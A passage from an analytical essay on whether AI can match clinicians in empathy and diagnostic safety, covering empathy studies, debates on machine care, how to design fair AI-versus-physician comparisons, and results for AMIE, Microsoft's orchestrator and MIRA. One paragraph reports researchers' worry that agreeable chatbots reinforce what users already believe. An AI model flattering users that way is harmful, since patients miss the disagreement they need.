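People may also rate AI empathy higher and still choose a human. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between two truthfully labelled decks of cards, "human" and "AI". In the first three of their four studies, people imagined events such as learning that their father had died, and chose a human response 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet in the first study they rated the AI replies they received almost 0.9 points higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale. The gap was only about 0.2 points in the third study, where the researchers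 had selected the human replies for quality. The 57% preference in the first study was slight, and a quarter of the people in that study chose the AI most of the time. According to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

### Whether caring has to cost something

In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and one of Rubin's co-authors, explains this preference by describing empathy as a "costly signal". A friend who sits through a long, difficult conversation gives up time and attention, which is a reason to think she will probably be there next month too. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) likewise argues that real empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that it does this less well when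 it takes little effort or is automated. A chatbot can comfort a million people at once, so its comfort is not evidence that any one of them matters to it.

The argument depends on people seeing the machine's reply as effortless, but Wenger's participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, perhaps because they judged effort by length and polish. Perry could answer that the participants mostly chose the human anyway, and that in the second study perceived effort raised the ratings of human replies more than those of AI replies.

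The argument also fits some clinicians better than others. A family doctor who stays late with a patient gives her good reason to expect help next year. A specialist she will see only once gives her no such reason, however kind he is, but nobody concludes that his kindness is worthless.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues against making the value of empathy depend on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it genuine, and therapy doesn't lose value because some people distrust psychologists. Attitudes to machines could also change. This is a fair reply to an argument based only on ratings, but it doesn't show that a machine has anything like a parent's concern.

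### Whether feeling has to guide attention

Montemayor and colleagues make the stronger claim that empathic AI is either impossible or unethical. They build on Halpern's point that a clinician's feeling guides her attention, and add that her wish to help guides it too. Software has no wish to help, so they conclude that it attends to the right thing only by accident, and that hospitals should therefore not leave vulnerable people in its care.

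"By accident" seems wrong. A smoke alarm doesn't want to save anyone, but it doesn't go off in a fire by accident, because people designed and tested it to do so. Engineers can likewise train a system to respond when a tired woman says it's been a difficult year and goes quiet, and researchers can count how often it misses such moments. It may miss many, but that would be a finding about one system, and Montemayor and colleagues want to establish a limit that would apply to every future system.

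They also concede more than their conclusion suggests. They write that the person who empathizes needs no particular inner experience, as long as she follows the patient's emotional shifts attentively. They do require her to have a motive directed at the patient. But they exempt diagnostics and other uses of AI outside patient care from their objection, so even if they are right, their argument is no reason to keep software from reading scans.

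Their comparison with psychopaths is more useful. Psychopaths can be very good at recognizing what others feel while lacking remorse, and Montemayor and colleagues fear machines with the same combination. A psychopath is dangerous because he uses his insight for his own ends, whereas a chatbot's ends are set by its developers, who often want it to be agreeable. The Association for Psychological Science reports that researchers worry such systems reinforce what users already believe. A woman who has decided that her exhaustion is just due to age may find a chatbot very understanding when she needs someone to disagree with her.

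### The debate in the BMJ

*Could artificial intelligence make doctors obsolete?* (Goldhahn, Rampton and Spinas, 2019) reprints a 2018 debate from the BMJ. Vanessa Rampton, who works on health and social policy, and Giatgen Spinas, an endocrinologist, argued that it could not. They cited the physician Francis Peabody, who wrote in 1927 that a doctor must come to see the heart-valve case in the second bed as Henry Jones, who lies awake worrying about his wife and children. They argued that only another person can do this, because doctor and patient are both vulnerable to illness and death. They compared this concern to friendship, which must be mutual.

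The comparison is weak because patients do not have to care about their doctors in return. The point about mortality is stronger. Electronics360's *Could Machines Make Doctors Obsolete?* quotes a commentary's argument that nobody wants a machine that cannot understand dying to tell them they are dying. That is a good reason to want a person in the room for a terminal diagnosis, but it has little force for a bladder infection.

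Jörg Goldhahn of ETH Zurich, who took the other side, bases his argument on such differences between patients. He says many people, especially younger ones with minor complaints, simply want the right diagnosis and a treatment that works. Others might prefer a robot for an embarrassing problem. Patients can also trust a machine more, he argues, if it has no conflicts of interest. He suggests that software could guide people through the end of life, but his source is an entry for a research project, not a result.

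*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It treats the patient's sense that someone truly cares as essential in mental health therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, but as less important for an AI assistant that only has to help. Most diagnoses fall between these cases, such as a diabetes diagnosis that takes five minutes to deliver but may begin thirty years of treatment.

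### Sham concern, from a machine and from a tired doctor

Montemayor and colleagues argue that simulated empathy is manipulative because it triggers the responses people have towards others who are in tune with them, even though nobody is in tune with them. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* calls a machine's claim to share a feeling "untruthful", however eloquent it is. Thornton compares AI empathy with placebos, and the newsletter Mindful AI explains that although placebos do relieve pain, doctors still may not lie to patients to get the effect.

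A patient could be wrong about whether a human wrote the message, or about whether the writer feels anything. A hospital can prevent the first mistake by telling him that software wrote it. It can do much to prevent the second by having the software avoid sentences like "my heart goes out to you". "Many people find this result frightening, and you can ask me anything about it" is true whoever writes it. Rubin's results suggest that such wording would also lose less of its effect when patients know the source, because it conveys understanding without claiming to share a feeling.

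Disclosure does not help everyone, since a person with dementia may forget the explanation and believe the voice belongs to a friend. Montemayor and colleagues would rather give up the benefit than get it by deceiving the patient. For competent patients who know what they are using, they accept something like a "smart journal" that reflects emotions back. They object mainly to calling it empathy, because they fear the name would teach the public to expect less from people.

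A physician eleven hours into her shift might tell a patient "this must be very hard for you" because she learned to say it, while thinking about her next admission. Rampton and Spinas concede that humans can perform a social role while emotionally disengaged. If sham concern is wrong because it deceives, hers is worse than a chatbot's, because the patient has every reason to believe her. Yet few people would call her a fraud. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care normally defines empathy as understanding what the patient feels and communicating that understanding, so requiring real feeling holds machines to a stricter standard than doctors.

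Critics of AI empathy can still reply that the physician could have cared, and on a better day would have. Her patient can reasonably be disappointed in her, and the hospital can shorten her shift. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* makes this argument and blames the high ratings for AI on health systems that prevent clinicians from being human. The argument is a persuasive case for better working conditions. But if a clearly identified chatbot would understand tonight's patient better than she does, her capacity to care on another night does him little good.

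### Letting the machine diagnose and a person explain

Many people would divide the work between AI and doctors. Liu, Keane and Denniston (2018), in *Time to regenerate*, wanted future doctors to bring "their humanity to the machine–patient interface". Rampton and Spinas expected AI to add to medical knowledge and doctors to help patients come to terms with what medicine cannot fix. For the man with the cough, software would interpret the scan and the biopsy, and a physician would talk with him afterwards.

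This answers most of the objections to machine empathy, but diagnosis and empathy are hard to separate in practice. Where a diagnosis depends on what the patient confides, some of the empathy has to come before the result. Afterwards, the man will want answers as well as comfort. He will ask how certain the diagnosis is, whether it could be an old infection, and what would happen if he waited a month. Whoever accompanies him has to understand the diagnosis well enough to explain it, even if she has no power to change it.

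*Why care resists coding*, a 2026 paper on the moral limits of medical AI, argues mainly against AI that replaces clinicians' direct work with patients. It accepts AI that supports clinicians, as long as the clinicians remain answerable for both interpreting results and communicating them. The divided arrangement meets only half of that condition, because the physician communicates a result she did not interpret.

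Howcroft and colleagues propose the reverse division for written messages, in which a clinician writes the medical content and AI adds the warmth. This makes sense given the ratings, and it keeps a human in charge of accuracy. But Rubin's participants rated human replies lower when they suspected AI help. In BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that even sincere words may feel hollow as people come to assume that AI wrote every message, in which case physicians would lose credit for the kind sentences they write themselves.

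Eric Topol, who disputed the evidence in the JAMA essay, has long hoped that AI would give doctors more time for patients, and he subtitled his 2019 book *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Healthcare Human Again*. The Topol Review, which the British government commissioned, argued for automating mundane tasks so that staff could concentrate on the human side of care, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence on the current and future practice* of cancer genomics. Lantos, in *Empathy in the Age of AI*, recalls that thoughtful physicians shared this optimism for years because they assumed machines could handle the billing but could never be empathic. The ratings have undermined the assumption that machines could never be empathic, at least in writing.

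Whether software gives patients more time with their physicians depends on what employers do with the time it saves. Suppose a physician sees 20 patients a day for 20 minutes each, and software saves her five minutes of typing per visit. Her clinic could give every patient five more minutes of conversation, or it could cut visits to 15 minutes and book six more patients. Topol hopes for the first, while Montemayor and colleagues expect financial pressure to push health systems towards paying for fewer human hours. Both are predictions, and less paperwork is compatible with either. To find out which happens there, a clinic would have to record how many minutes its physicians spend talking with each patient before and after the software arrives.

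## What counts as a fair safety comparison

Letting software diagnose patients while a physician explains the result makes sense only if the software's diagnoses are at least as safe as a physician's. To find out, researchers have to decide whom to compare the software with, which patients to test it on, and what counts as a mistake. Two honest teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same software if they made these choices differently.

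### Compared with whom, and on which patients

Suppose that software finds 88 of every 100 lung cancers on X-rays, an average radiologist finds 85, and the best chest radiologist in the country finds 95. The software is safer than the average radiologist but less safe than the best. If a patient's X-ray would go to whoever is on duty at his local hospital, the software should be compared with that person. The best radiologist is a relevant comparison only if the hospital could send her the image. Many clinicians want a higher standard. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered four specialties, 64.1% thought that AI for screening should beat the average specialist, and about a fifth of the radiologists and dermatologists thought it should beat the best.

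The care a patient receives can also be better than any one clinician would provide. British breast screening uses a first reader, a second reader and a consensus process. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography system primarily with the first reader and secondarily with the second reader and the consensus. Women in the screening programme receive the final joint decision, so software that outperforms the first reader does not necessarily outperform the care they already get.

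For some patients, the alternative to an AI system's advice is no care at all. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a safety test from 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. They calculated that doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, while following an AI system's advice risked it in 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing. This comparison is relevant to a patient who cannot get an appointment, but not to one whose specialist will reply tomorrow. Wu and colleagues also tested general physicians on the same cases, because these physicians have to decide what to do while the patient waits for the specialist.

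The mix of cases matters as much as the comparator. One of the studies behind the JAMA essay used 56 difficult cases, according to Medical Economics. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticizes another comparison, which used only the simplest complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, from a virtual urgent-care service. Neither selection resembles a general clinic, where a physician has to notice the rare dangerous cough among many harmless ones.

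In the urgent-care study, the AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases. Software that declines the cases it is unsure of will look more accurate because it is scored only on the rest. Declining may still be the right behaviour, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) argues that a system should pass ambiguous cases to an expert. But then researchers should score the AI and the experts together, including how long the patients in the declined cases wait and what happens to them.

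### What each side may know and use

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the source of the 56 difficult cases, 21 physicians, 17 of them in primary care, questioned a simulated case record through a chat window and ordered tests, just as the AI did. The researchers barred them from search engines, language models and other online sources, partly because search engines now show AI-written summaries. They wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability, which is a reasonable aim. However, a family doctor with a baffling case would normally look things up, phone a colleague or refer the patient. The study can show that AI beats physicians working from memory, but physicians seldom handle such cases from memory alone.

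*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) gave nine clinicians and an AI system the same records of 110 patients with rare diseases, but not the same help in interpreting them. The clinicians could not use references or tools, while the AI system had a component that retrieves medical knowledge.

A fairer comparison would let physicians and AI each use whatever they would have in practice. This sets a higher standard for autonomous AI, because many physicians now use AI themselves. AI alone would increasingly replace care from physicians who use AI, so outperforming unaided physicians is weak evidence that it is the safer choice.

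Giving clinicians and software the same written record can also favour the software, because someone has already questioned the patient and decided which answers mattered enough to write down. If the record mentions the tired woman's night sweats, the hardest part of her diagnosis may be over before the test begins. The clinicians in the test also cannot examine her or notice that she looked away.

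### Who decides what the right answer was

A biopsy can often settle whether a lump is cancer, but for many other conditions the reference standard is the opinion of experts, who disagree. Gitau's example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Diagnosing it requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the bone marrow, and experienced specialists differ on what counts as a plasma cell in borderline cases. A label decided by majority vote doesn't show that the case was borderline. An AI with "94% accuracy" against such labels agrees with a particular group of experts 94% of the time.

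Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed how much a result can depend on the choice of experts. They had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. When the students' answers were scored against the labels in the public collection that supplied the images, the AI's help raised their accuracy significantly, from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same images without seeing the labels and judged 23 of them too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

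Part of the problem may be that the AI had learned from the same collection's labels. Where those labels were wrong, the AI could repeat the error, and a student who followed it would be marked correct. But the new panel was not clearly more reliable. Its members agreed poorly before they discussed the images, and Baltay and colleagues present the panel's verdicts as a competing standard without claiming they are better. A test on 27 images is also less likely to detect a real gain than a test on 50.

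Experts often disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist the researchers believed. The paper recommends that several clinicians apply the same scoring rules to the same cases without seeing the AI's score or one another's, and that researchers decide in advance how to settle disagreements. In the urgent-care study that Sensible Medicine criticizes, the physicians who judged the answers were not blinded.

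Using expert opinion as the standard also prevents a comparison from showing that software outperforms the experts. The software can at best match them, because anything it detects that they overlooked counts as a mistake. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, warn against directly comparing accuracy figures from different studies, because the studies use different experts and different patients. An AI that scored 92% in one study is not necessarily better than clinicians who scored 88% in another.

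### How the more accurate diagnostician can do more harm

Suppose everyone accepts the reference standard, and 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A clinician and an AI each assess all 1,000.

| | Clinician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Ill patients missed | 15 | 20 |
| False alarms | 90 | 45 |
| Correct answers | 895 (89.5%) | 935 (93.5%) |

The AI makes 40 fewer mistakes than the clinician in total. It raises 45 fewer false alarms but misses five more ill people, who are sent home. If a miss does *w* times as much harm as a false alarm, the clinician's total harm is 15*w* + 90 and the AI's is 20*w* + 45. The AI therefore does more harm than the clinician when *w* is greater than 9, even though it is more accurate.

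A weight of nine is realistic. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation, and a common recommendation is to choose the extensive one when the probability is at least 10%. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, which makes sense if the benefit of treating a cancer properly is nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation.

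But when Van Calster and colleagues consulted clinicians in several countries, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%, which correspond to weights of 19 and 1.5. In the example above, a weight of 19 gives the clinician a harm score of 375 and the AI 425, so the clinician is safer. With a weight of 1.5, the scores are 112.5 and 75, so the AI is safer. Two reasonable doctors could therefore disagree about which diagnostician to use, even with the same results in front of them.

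Some popular measures don't show this disagreement. The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0.75 for both the clinician and the AI. Van Calster and colleagues object that the index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine.

The answer also depends on how many patients are ill. If 10 of the 1,000 are ill, the AI does less harm unless a miss counts more than 99 times as much as a false alarm. If 500 are ill, the AI does more harm whenever a miss counts more than a false alarm. So even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the AI might be safer for screening healthy people and the clinician safer for patients whom other doctors already suspect are ill.

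Another advantage of an AI that produces a probability is that its developers can move the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold would catch more ill patients but also cause more false alarms. Before concluding that the AI in the example is too dangerous, researchers should agree on how bad a missed case is, set the threshold to match and test the AI again.

Misses also differ in how much harm they do. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate the harm of each possible action and gave severe errors more weight than mild ones. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. Researchers who looked only for false or dangerous statements in the AI's advice would have overlooked most of the severe errors.

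### How long to wait and how much worse is acceptable

When an AI and a radiologist both clear a woman's mammogram, nobody takes a biopsy, so researchers learn of a missed cancer only if it appears later. For this reason, the study of Google's system followed women for 39 months. MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of AI-supported mammography, also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that MASAI did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient. If AI finds more cancers at screening, some of the additional women diagnosed may live longer and others may have surgery they did not need, and researchers cannot tell the two groups apart by counting cancers.

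Many of these studies test whether AI is "non-inferior" to clinicians. Researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest loss of performance they would accept, and AI passes if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. The study of Google's system used a margin of 5%. A margin of five percentage points on sensitivity would allow almost five more missed cancers for every 100 women with cancer, and on specificity it would allow almost 500 more false alarms for every 10,000 healthy women. A hospital might reasonably accept such a loss in exchange for much faster results. But a "non-inferior" AI may still be worse than clinicians, and choosing the margin, like choosing *w*, is a judgement about harm.

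Non-inferiority is also stricter than finding no significant difference. A small study can have such a wide confidence interval that it fails to detect that AI is worse. The same interval would make the AI fail a non-inferiority test, since the researchers could not rule out a serious loss.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 900 people have a common, slow-growing cancer and 100 have a rare, aggressive one. Clinicians find 85% of each type and miss 150 cancers in total. An AI finds 90% of the common type but only 60% of the rare one, and misses 130. The AI has a higher overall sensitivity, at 87%, but it misses 40 of the aggressive cancers, compared with 15 for the clinicians. Gitau warns that software for myeloma could have this problem, doing well on typical plasma cells but failing on an abnormal form that is most common in high-grade disease.

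The remedy is to report results separately for each group that might differ. The study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used 275,900 cases to test non-inferiority separately for each of four makes of mammography machine and each of seven sites. A study with a few hundred patients may include only a handful from a minority group or with a rare form of the disease, too few to support firm conclusions about them.

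The average error rate for a single reading also doesn't show what happens when many hospitals use the same system. Suppose each radiologist misses 15% of cancers and their errors are independent. If a patient with cancer gets a second opinion at another hospital, both radiologists will miss her cancer 2.25% of the time. If both hospitals replace their radiologists with the same AI, which misses 10%, each reading is more accurate, but the second hospital's copy misses the same cancers as the first, so 10% of patients with cancer remain undiagnosed even after a second opinion.

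Computer scientists call the use of one model across many institutions an algorithmic monoculture. According to the summary of Kleinberg and Raghavan's work in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a shared scoring rule may look best to each institution that adopts it and still leave everyone worse off overall, because its failures are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes one model's errors across institutions as perfectly correlated.

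Real cases are less extreme than the example. Two radiologists often miss the same faint tumour, so their errors are not independent. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), language models can give different answers to the same question, and clinicians and models may share a fault, such as fixing on a first impression, without failing on the same patients. Hospitals therefore have to test both on the same cases to measure how much their errors overlap. One advantage of a shared error is that engineers who find it can correct it everywhere at once.

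### When the equipment or the patients change

Results from one place may not hold in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI reading mammograms alone and found an average AUC of about 0.89. The AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the predicted range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. A clinic that buys such software could get an excellent reader or a mediocre one, and it can't tell which from the pooled average. Sánchez reports that a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC of only 0.63 in an outside test when hospitals were already using it.

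Equipment is one source of variation. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 498 machines in the United Kingdom and found that image-processing settings and software versions differed between machines and over time, but it did not measure whether these differences affected any AI. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested AI models for a type of breast ultrasound and found that some generalized adequately after a software update while others generalized poorly. When researchers ran Google's system on live data at 12 British sites, its threshold needed recalibration because the data differed from the earlier images.

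The AI also changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers. A trial of one version is therefore uncertain evidence about the next, and an upgrade can improve one result without helping women whose cancers screening would otherwise miss. The comparison needs repeating, at least in part, whenever the software, the machines or the patients change.

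### Better processes and better health

Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco who co-wrote *First, do NOHARM*, made a broader objection to the JAMA essay in a LinkedIn post. The University of California, San Francisco, republished the post as *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Ranji drew on Donabedian's triad, a standard way of assessing health care by its structures, processes and outcomes. For the man with the cough, structure includes whether the hospital has a working scanner and trained staff, process includes whether someone orders the right biopsy, and the outcome is how long and how well he lives.

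Ranji argues that decades of work on improving hospitals show that doing better on measurable processes does not necessarily mean better care. Some processes are closely linked to good outcomes, but health systems have adopted others on weak evidence. Many of the studies that favour AI measure processes such as gathering information, choosing tests and following guidelines, often with simulated patients. Even if all their results on those processes are correct, they do not show whether using AI would make patients healthier.

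His example is a randomized trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Some clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, had help from a language model, and others did not. The odds that reviewers found an appropriate diagnosis in the notes were 1.74 times as high with the model's help. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

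This is a good warning, but weak evidence that better diagnoses don't help. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so even perfect diagnoses could have improved the two-week result only slightly. The trial also tested clinicians with AI, while the JAMA essay is about AI alone. Clinicians fully followed the model's advice in less than a fifth of the 1,000 urgent alerts that experts reviewed, so Emanuel could reasonably blame the clinicians for the missing benefit.

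Ranji wants real-world comparisons that measure clinical outcomes, patients' experience, safety and unintended consequences. Few products have been tested this way. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 22 of 521 AI devices authorized in the United States had support from a randomized trial. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a JAMA summit by Angus, Khera and colleagues, adds that most standards for responsible AI check safety monitoring or compliance with procedures rather than whether patients do better.

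However, Agweyu and colleagues report that an outcome trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths, and developers may replace the model before the trial ends. If earlier trials have shown that treating a disease early helps, a test's greater accuracy is fairly good evidence of benefit, provided it finds the same kind of disease as those trials treated. Ranji's demand applies most strongly to open-ended consultations, where nobody has established which of a physician's actions make patients healthier.

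### Whether AI has to be much safer than a clinician

Many people hold machines to a higher standard than humans. A hospital in Copenhagen began using AI to grade knee osteoarthritis without immediate supervision, and it misclassified the first patient. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey of the radiology department's staff. The 44 people in the analysis would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI. In an earlier test, the software had an error rate of 13% and human readers had rates of 10% to 14%, so neither would have met the standard the staff set for AI.

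The women in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, also found a missed cancer easier to forgive in a radiologist than in an AI, because to err is human. That explains the double standard but doesn't justify it, because the cancer is equally dangerous whoever misses it. Two of the women gave a better reason when they pointed out that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, whereas a systematic error in an AI could be catastrophic.

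Uncertain measurement is another good reason to require an AI to have a bigger lead over clinicians. Suppose clinicians are known to miss 15% of ill patients and an AI missed 12% in a test with 300 ill patients. The 95% confidence interval for the AI runs from about 8% to 16%, so the AI could be slightly worse than the clinicians, and a bigger lead would help protect patients against that possibility. If the AI missed 12% of 3,000 ill patients instead, the interval would narrow to about 11% to 13%, and this reason for a bigger lead would mostly disappear. However, a larger test can't correct for differences between the test and the clinic, so the hospital also needs results from its own machines and patients.

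Even an AI that misses only 5% of cancers can, after a bad software update, fail in every hospital that uses it at once. This risk of correlated failure justifies precautions, but requiring higher average accuracy is a poor one. Hospitals would gain more from continuous monitoring, a second system from another developer and a way to return quickly to human readers.

Loss of control is the hardest of these worries to dismiss. A hospital that has let its radiologists go, or let them lose their skills, cannot easily return to human diagnosis if the software deteriorates. Waiting keeps both options open, so it is reasonable to want a larger advantage from the software before making a change that is hard to undo. This argument is weaker if the hospital hands over only one task at first and keeps enough skilled staff to take it back.

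Delaying an AI's use until it meets any further margin harms patients. Suppose that a health service sees 10,000 people with a disease each year, that its clinicians miss 15% of them, that an AI reliably misses 12%, and that both raise the same number of false alarms. If the service waits until the AI misses only half as many as the clinicians do, 300 more people will go undiagnosed each year than if it used the AI now. If the developers take three years to meet that target, 900 more people will go undiagnosed, and none of them will know that the rule affected them.

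Lenskjold and colleagues answer their own question with "Not necessarily", as long as AI maintains reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments. They also ask whether slightly worse AI might be acceptable where there are too few radiologists, which is plausible if the scans would otherwise go unread. Cabitza and colleagues, whose framework *Paper to Pixels* summarizes, would set a minimum accuracy for each task based on how critical it is, how well humans perform it and how much error clinical practice can tolerate. Software that looks for meningitis would then have to meet a stricter standard than software that grades arthritic knees, and the same would apply to doctors doing those tasks.

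## How AI systems and clinicians compare today

AI systems have beaten physicians by the widest margins in tests without real patients. The margins shrink as the tests become more like ordinary care, and when researchers tried a conversational system in a working clinic, its diagnoses were about as good as the clinicians'. The studies tested different systems, some already old, so the pattern is rough. It still matters because the claim that AI alone would be the best care concerns real patients in clinics.

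### Actors and simulated hospitals

Medical schools test students by having them question actors who have learned a patient's symptoms and history. Google ran a similar test of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model system that interviews patients. AMIE and primary care physicians held consultations with actors by text chat, and other physicians rated their performance. Medical Economics reports that across 159 simulated consultations, the physician raters judged AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for the primary care physicians. The figures were 85% and 50% for taking a medical history, and 88% and 35% for asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body.

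AMIE had to take the history itself in this test, which is work that a written record leaves out. But physicians seldom diagnose people by typing to them, and ratings like these reward thoroughness, so a doctor who recognises a migraine after three questions may score badly for not asking about unrelated symptoms. The actors also knew their symptoms and had nothing to hide. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which later tested AMIE with real patients, lists what actors do not fully capture, including anxiety, unpredictable symptoms and the very different ways people describe them.

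Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator starts with little information about a patient and decides what to ask about the patient's history, what matters in the physical examination and which tests to order. Several AI agents act as a panel of physicians who challenge one another's conclusions, and the system revises its list of possible diagnoses after each result. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, says, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," and contrasts the system's step-by-step process with the multiple-choice questions of earlier tests.

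In the first version of the study, from 2025, the physicians worked without books, colleagues or the internet. The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published on October 22, 2026, also includes results for physicians who used reference materials. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians found the correct diagnosis 36.1% of the time with references and 22% without, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The orchestrator, now running on OpenAI's GPT-5, found it 83.2% of the time. The "up to 4 times" in that title therefore applies only to the comparison with physicians who had no references. The system was about 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who had them.

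With references, the physicians scored 14 percentage points higher but still trailed the AI by 47 points. This weakens the objection that they did badly only because the researchers had barred them from using references. But the physicians were generalists, so the result does not show how the AI compares with a generalist and a specialist working together.

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* questioned whether the system in the 2025 version was finding rare diseases but missing common ones. The new version partly answers this by adding 325 emergency department patients whom the hospital admitted, with illnesses ranging from common to rare. The orchestrator diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and the generalists 46.8%. These hospital records are also less likely to have been in an AI's training data than cases published with their answers in a famous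 journal.

Running several agents as a panel mostly saved money. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, OpenAI's o3 model alone reached 78.6% accuracy at an estimated $7,850 per case. The orchestrator that ran the panel reached 79.9% for $2,397, about 19% less than the physicians spent. Avoiding unnecessary tests also matters to patients, because a scan can reveal a harmless lump that leads to surgery. However, International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) points out that the research used simulations, so no one paid for the tests or was harmed by them.

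MIRA, the system that works in a simulated hospital, has a smaller lead over the physicians. Its developers built the simulation from more than 500 real emergency cases, and the simulated patient answered from the documented history. MIRA and the physicians had the same eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). MIRA's diagnostic accuracy averaged 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for the physicians, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that the comparison covered 311 of the cases.

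This comparison is more even than most because both sides had the same tools, but accounts of who the physicians were differ. The press release mentions a panel of six from several specialities. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol attributes the 78.1% to four board-certified physicians (doctors who have passed their specialist exams) and says a mixed group with two trainees did worse. He also notes that MIRA ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer model might widen the lead.

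The peer-review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the paper on MIRA, shows how much such a lead can depend on the scoring. In the first submitted version, the AI scored 94.6% and the physicians 5.1% on matching the medication that patients were already taking. One referee explained that the gap was so large because the researchers had told the AI to list every drug, while a physician could write "continue home meds", which is normal in a hospital, and get no credit. Four of the six physicians in that version were trainees, and none was a certified emergency specialist. The researchers later changed the comparison group.

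The referees also had objections that using better-qualified physicians would not resolve. Every patient had one of eight diagnoses and needed admission, and the researchers had left out patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous. If anyone ordered a test that the real hospital had not done, the system returned no result. Another referee thought that taking the simulated patient's history was closer to extracting information than to learning something new, because the patient could repeat only what was in the notes.

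These cases also included almost no patients who turned out to be well, so they can be used to measure how often an AI names the right disease when there is one, but not its specificity. A system that suspected serious illness too readily would lose few points on such a test, but it would frighten many people in general practice, where most coughs go away.

### Real records, without the patient in the room

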